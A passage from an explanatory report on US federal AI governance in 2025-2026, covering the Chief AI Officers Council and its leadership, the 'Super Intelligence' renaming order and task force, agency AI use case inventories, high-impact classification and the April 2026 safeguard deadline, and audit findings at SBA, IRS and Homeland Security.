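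In practice the two councils overlap heavily. An official who is both CIO and CAIO belongs to both. The CIO Council, which set the original format of the AI inventories, has also kept an interest in AI. Carter Farmer, then the EPA's CIO, said in June 2026 that the council was reusing AI work already done elsewhere in government. CIOs also have more control over spending than CAIOs. Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* reports that OMB told CIOs in March 2026 to start reporting the technology contracts they personally approve. Most purchases of AI are also purchases of information technology, so a CAIO who is not the CIO will often need the CIO's agreement to buy AI.

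### Barbaccia and his successor

Barbaccia became Federal CIO in January 2025, after a career spent mostly in the private sector. In July 2025, when the Action Plan came out, he also became the first federal Chief AI Officer, which OMB confirmed to MeriTalk. Section 3 of M-25-21, which sets out the other AI roles, does not mention this post. The post's duties seem to have been whatever OMB assigned, mainly leading the Council and carrying out the Action Plan's instructions on federal use of AI. In February 2026 Barbaccia took on a third job as acting head of GSA's Technology Transformation Services.

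OMB confirmed to Federal News Network that Barbaccia's last day would be 31 August 2026, but did not say who would act as Federal CIO or federal CAIO afterwards. Thomas Flagg had joined as deputy federal CIO in May. Barbaccia returned to Palantir, a data analysis company.

Will and Alder (2026), in *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO*, reported on 30 September that the White House had chosen Farmer, citing several unnamed sources. The report is probably right, because Barbaccia welcomed the choice on the record and the EPA had advertised Farmer's EPA job two days earlier. But OMB did not respond to a request for comment, and there seems to have been no public confirmation since then that Farmer has taken office. The report did not say whether he would also become federal CAIO.

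It is therefore unclear who leads the CAIO Council day to day. Under M-25-21, the OMB director chairs the Council unless a senior OMB official has been chosen to do it, so Vought is the chair if he has not designated anyone since August.

### Did the Council's membership change its purpose?

*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), the Brookings study that found the Council still organizing itself, also argues that the Council now has a different purpose. It calls Biden's approach "governance-led adoption", in which agencies adopted AI through a structure of reviews, inventories and safeguards. It calls Trump's "adoption-led governance", which keeps much of that structure but redesigns it to speed up deployment. The study argues that this shift is visible in the people on the Council as well as in the memoranda.

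They used Leadership Connect, a directory of officials, to identify 17 members of the Biden-era Council and nine of the Trump-era one, then looked up the members' careers. They report that 89% of the Trump-era members had come from another government job, compared with 19% of the Biden-era members. They conclude that Biden's Council was meant to bring in ideas from outside and that Trump's is meant to put AI to work inside agencies.

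The groups are too small to support much of this. In the group of nine, 89% is eight people, so one different career would change the figure by 11 percentage points. No whole number of people out of 17 gives 19%, but three out of 16 does, so the study may have left one member out of the calculation.

Denford and colleagues also classified Biden-era members by their last role before joining the Council, but Trump-era members by their current role. Nearly everyone on a council of federal officials currently works for the government. If the 89% comes from that rule, it is almost no evidence of where the members worked before joining.

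The membership lists have problems too. They include two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, although the State Department has had its own CAIO. Mayer appears as a Trump-era member despite reportedly leaving the Justice Department in early 2025. Christopher Alvares is on the Trump-era list, but Agriculture chose him as CAIO in 2023. Mangala Kuppa and Vijay Sharma are on the Biden-era list, but in October 2026 they were leading AI at Labor and Education. Zach Whitman, GSA's CAIO since November 2023, is on neither list. Many of the same people served under both Presidents, so comparisons of "Biden's" and "Trump's" members are hard to interpret.

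The shift toward government insiders on the Council, if it is real, could have happened without anyone planning it. M-25-21 lets agencies name an existing official as CAIO, and when a CAIO leaves, a deputy or a data officer often fills in.

"Adoption-led governance" is still a fair description of the April memoranda and the Action Plan, but the evidence for it comes from the documents themselves, and the study of members adds very little. Denford and colleagues also predict that a Council focused on deployment will let capable agencies advance quickly while others fall behind. That is plausible, but testing it would require evidence of what the Council does, not just who belongs to it.

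### "Super intelligence" and the Clayton task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. In technical writing, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. The order uses the term for anything that already meets the definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which can include a simple program that predicts which forms contain errors.

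The order changes vocabulary but not the governance rules. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not replace the statutory definition of AI or require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. M-25-21 therefore still applies to the same systems. Trump gave the assistant to the president for science and technology 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the statutes.

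Some officers' titles have changed. By 19 October, Treasury had a chief SI officer, and Health and Human Services and NASA had acting ones, while other departments still had chief AI officers. Agencies were still mixing the terms "SI" and "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). For example, the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

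The "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, could matter more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the OPM director who wrote the advice on AI in hiring. They report to the President and the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the task force's role as mostly outreach to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

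The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the group had adopted its charter. In November the administration chose Clayton to be interim head of the White House cyber office, in addition to his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

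Neither the renaming order nor the task force appears to have changed the CAIO Council's formal role. M-25-21 still makes the Council responsible for coordinating agencies' own use of AI, and the task force has no publicly reported authority over CAIOs, inventories or the minimum practices. The two bodies draw on some of the same agencies. Clayton's intelligence office has a seat on the Council, as do the CAIOs of Defense and OPM. But Clayton's task force has direct access to the President, while the Council has no publicly confirmed leader below Vought, so the task force is likely to prevail if the two disagree about how agencies should use AI.

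## What do the AI use case inventories show about adoption and safeguards?

The 2025 inventory, which OMB released in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses, 69% more than the final count for 2024. Much of that increase comes from changes in what agencies report. Agencies labeled 445 of the uses high-impact and had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven minimum practices to them. Shortly after the deadline, two of the three agencies with the most high-impact uses, Justice and Homeland Security, had published nothing showing that they had met it.

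### Who sets the rules?

Executive Order 13960 required the CIO Council to set the format of the inventories. The Council issued its first guidance in October 2021 and updated it in 2023, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Executive Order 14110 then gave OMB that responsibility. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories*, issued in August 2024, makes OMB's director responsible for the instructions, citing both that order and the Advancing American AI Act. GAO attributes the 2024 instructions to the Council, probably because they appeared on the Council's website.

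OMB kept the job of issuing inventory instructions after Biden's order was revoked, and the job did not go back to the Council. M-25-21 says OMB will issue detailed instructions on the inventory and its scope, and the 2025 instructions again name OMB's director as the responsible official.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are still exempt from the inventory, though Defense keeps its own count. GAO reported in October 2026 that this count stood at 378 uses in February 2026. Like M-25-21, the inventory excludes national security systems and most research. Agencies must include uses at every stage from development to retirement, as well as AI that contractors develop for them. OMB lets them withhold an entry from the public version on legal grounds, such as an exemption in freedom-of-information law, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment.

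OMB had published its instructions in earlier years, but in 2025 it first circulated them privately. A reporter obtained the June 2025 version, and FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* noted in January 2026 that there was still no public one. By about February, OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, directed readers to a folder of instructions. By then the deadline for agencies to post their inventories had passed. (A 43-day government shutdown had already moved it from 2 December to 28 January.)

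OMB also now has agencies report common commercial tools in a separate consolidated list, which covers 20 everyday kinds of use, including drafting documents, summarizing reports, transcribing meetings and generating code. An agency can enter each kind once, however many offices use it, but must still report any high-impact use individually. Some agencies add more detail. The consolidated list that accompanies the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, estimates the number of licenses.

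As a result, a chatbot that 50,000 employees use to draft letters may add nothing to the count of individual uses, while a prototype that three scientists are testing adds one.

### What did agencies report for 2025?

Five agencies account for just over half of the 3,611 uses: Health and Human Services (447), NASA (425), Veterans Affairs (367), Energy (340) and Justice (314). Government Executive reports 56 submitting agencies, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 that documented individual uses. The other 15 may have submitted only a consolidated list.

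Most of the entries are not working systems. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent database built from OMB's file, gives this breakdown:

- 1,479 uses (41%) were in pre-deployment, meaning that agencies were still developing or acquiring them;
- 1,040 (29%) were deployed;
- 440 (12%) were pilots;
- 314 (9%) were retired.

The remaining 338 uses have no recorded stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 uses were deployed or piloted, but that figure equals the total minus the pre-deployment and retired uses, so it seems to include the 338. Without them, 1,480 uses are known to be deployed or piloted.

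Adoption is concentrated in large agencies. Those with more than 15,000 employees reported 76% of all uses, up from 69% in 2024, while the 11 smallest agencies reported 60 uses in total. Brookings also found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave this information.

### How fast is adoption growing?

The inventories support several growth rates, depending on which 2024 count and which agencies are included.

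| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the first 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Against the later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Later count, without NASA or Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

Government Executive used the first count, which OMB had compiled before several agencies submitted their inventories. By 23 January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had reached 2,133 use cases. The 2025 total also includes many late submissions, because OMB released it 11 weeks after the agencies' deadline. The 69% figure is therefore the fairer comparison.

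NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed significantly (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research and development projects it had previously left out. Energy's count rose from 79 to 340, and it too has had trouble deciding which research to report. Officials at both agencies had told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because that year's guidance clarified the definition of research and development, so part of the 2025 increase may reverse that fall.

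Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

The consolidated list, by contrast, hides growth in the use of ordinary office tools. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That is probably better evidence of widespread adoption than the 3,611 entries.

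Federal AI use was already growing quickly before the April 2025 memoranda. GAO's July 2025 audit of 11 agencies found that reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. M-25-21 may have sped up adoption, but the inventories cannot show by how much. They are also a poor guide to the earlier trend because many early inventories were incomplete or wrong. In its December 2023 audit of 23 large civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 correct their inventories.

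### Why did the high-impact share fall?

High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, while the two older risk categories made up 16% of the 2024 inventory.

| Agency | Rights- or safety-impacting, 2024 | High-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 | 215 of 367 |
| Justice | 124 of 240 | 114 of 314 |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 | 55 of 238 |
| Energy | 3 of 79 | 29 of 340 |
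| Social Security Administration | 9 of 23 | 9 of 33 |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 | 2 of 447 |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 |
| All agencies | 351 of 2,133 | 445 of 3,611 |

The number of uses that need safeguards rose by 94 even as their share fell, so the lower share does not by itself mean weaker protection. NASA alone added more than 400 entries, nearly all low-risk research, which pulled the percentage down. Because the mix of uses also changed, the share could have fallen even if every agency had applied the 2024 definitions.

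Following the same uses from one year to the next is a better test. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 were still labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Another eight gained the label. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The 32 also include machine learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. Justice is the clearest case of a large agency where coverage shrank, since it reported 74 more uses than in 2024 but ten fewer risky ones. The narrower test seems to have had a modest effect on the totals but a nontrivial one on people under investigation.

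Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category, for AI that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but the agency has decided is not. One is ELITE, a Homeland Security tool that extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the department says officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do. Even if officers make the final decision, the tool still influences which addresses they visit.

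Wirtschafter called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision when it is used to inform a human. Friedler would ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover many tools with little influence. OPM already thinks agencies apply the label too freely in hiring.

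Health and Human Services reported 447 AI uses and classed only two as high-impact, even though 89 concern health and medical services. Veterans Affairs reported 166 health uses and, across all categories, 215 high-impact uses. The departments' work differs, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, but a gap this large suggests that they also interpret "high-impact" differently.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline?

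OMB had told agencies to update their public inventories to show their compliance with the 3 April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the results of asking 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had applied every practice and had paused or ended any use that fell short; one high-impact use |
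| Veterans Affairs | Said it had complied; filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring plans in progress and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
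| EPA | Removed the label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| GSA | Said it had not had to end any use, but did not classify its uses by risk |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs did the most visible work. Its 90 deployed uses include AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it took four uses out of operation rather than run them without the safeguards.

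Energy and the EPA reduced their obligations by removing the high-impact label from AI uses. This wasn't necessarily evasion, since Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant may never have belonged in that category. But an agency that removes the label at the deadline avoids the safeguards just as it would with a waiver, and with less scrutiny, because the Chief AI Officer doesn't have to approve the change.

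Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop described excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact and such tools need no waiver. Most agencies did not mention waivers, although M-25-21 requires an agency with none to say so publicly.

Justice and Homeland Security together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. Because neither department posted updates, the public could not check whether they had followed the practices. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because the department had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

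### How much do the entries reveal?

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. It published this on 15 April, a day after OMB released the combined list, so the figure may not reflect every update that agencies made around the deadline.

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reports that about seven in ten of the 445 high-impact uses have no answer on any given safeguard, but OMB required answers only for deployed uses. The roughly 128 uses with answers are more informative. Agencies had completed an impact assessment for 37 of them and had one in progress for the other 91. They had established an appeals process for 16, had one in progress for 78, and treated the requirement as not applicable to the remaining 34.

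Even a complete entry may contain little detail, because OMB's form asks about most of the safeguards in multiple-choice questions. Homeland Security's inventory, updated on 12 June 2026, includes Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. On monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another agency operates.

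GAO found in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information, EconoTimes reported. In October, Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in *Just Security* that the inventory did not give the public enough detail to judge the risks of particular systems. Both can be right, since OMB does not require much detail.

*AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), a June opinion article, also criticized the lack of transparency. Friedler complained more specifically that Veterans Affairs gave less detail in the combined 2025 list than in 2024, when it had explained how it was protecting veterans from inappropriate uses. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care without publishing it.

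OMB presents the inventory as a source of transparency and asks agencies to write in plain language. The inventory does disclose some contentious uses. The Administration for Children and Families, for example, lists tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs. But some agencies still do not give each use a permanent identifier, so a system can be impossible to follow from year to year if its name changes.

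### What did auditors find in 2026?

Auditors can examine records that the public cannot, and their findings suggest that the inventories miss important uses.

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It posted its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, none labeled high-impact. In September the agency's inspector general reported that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

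The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. OMB's instructions required the agency to list the pilot even if the CAIO had exempted it from the minimum practices. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations and said it was still building its governance structures.

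The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt research, so the public could see fewer than half. GAO also found that the internal list was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools.

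The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed five IRS uses of AI and found testing documents for only one. IRS staff said they had checked the data in every case but had not made documentation a priority. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses "as of November 2026", according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). That is seven months after OMB's deadline. If the IRS kept those systems running in the meantime without waivers, it broke the central rule of M-25-21.

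An earlier inspector general's audit found that the Department of Homeland Security had left 66 AI uses out of its public inventory without a formal justification. In a March 2026 report, GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in government use of AI.

These audits cover only a few agencies, and auditors tend to choose places where they expect problems. Still, the SBA had told the public it had no high-impact uses, and only an outside review revealed the disputed one. Other agencies that report few or none, or that do not classify their uses, could have the same problem.

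M-25-21 requires another inventory for 2026. OMB does not appear to have published instructions for it by early December, although it may have sent them to agencies privately, as it did in June 2025.
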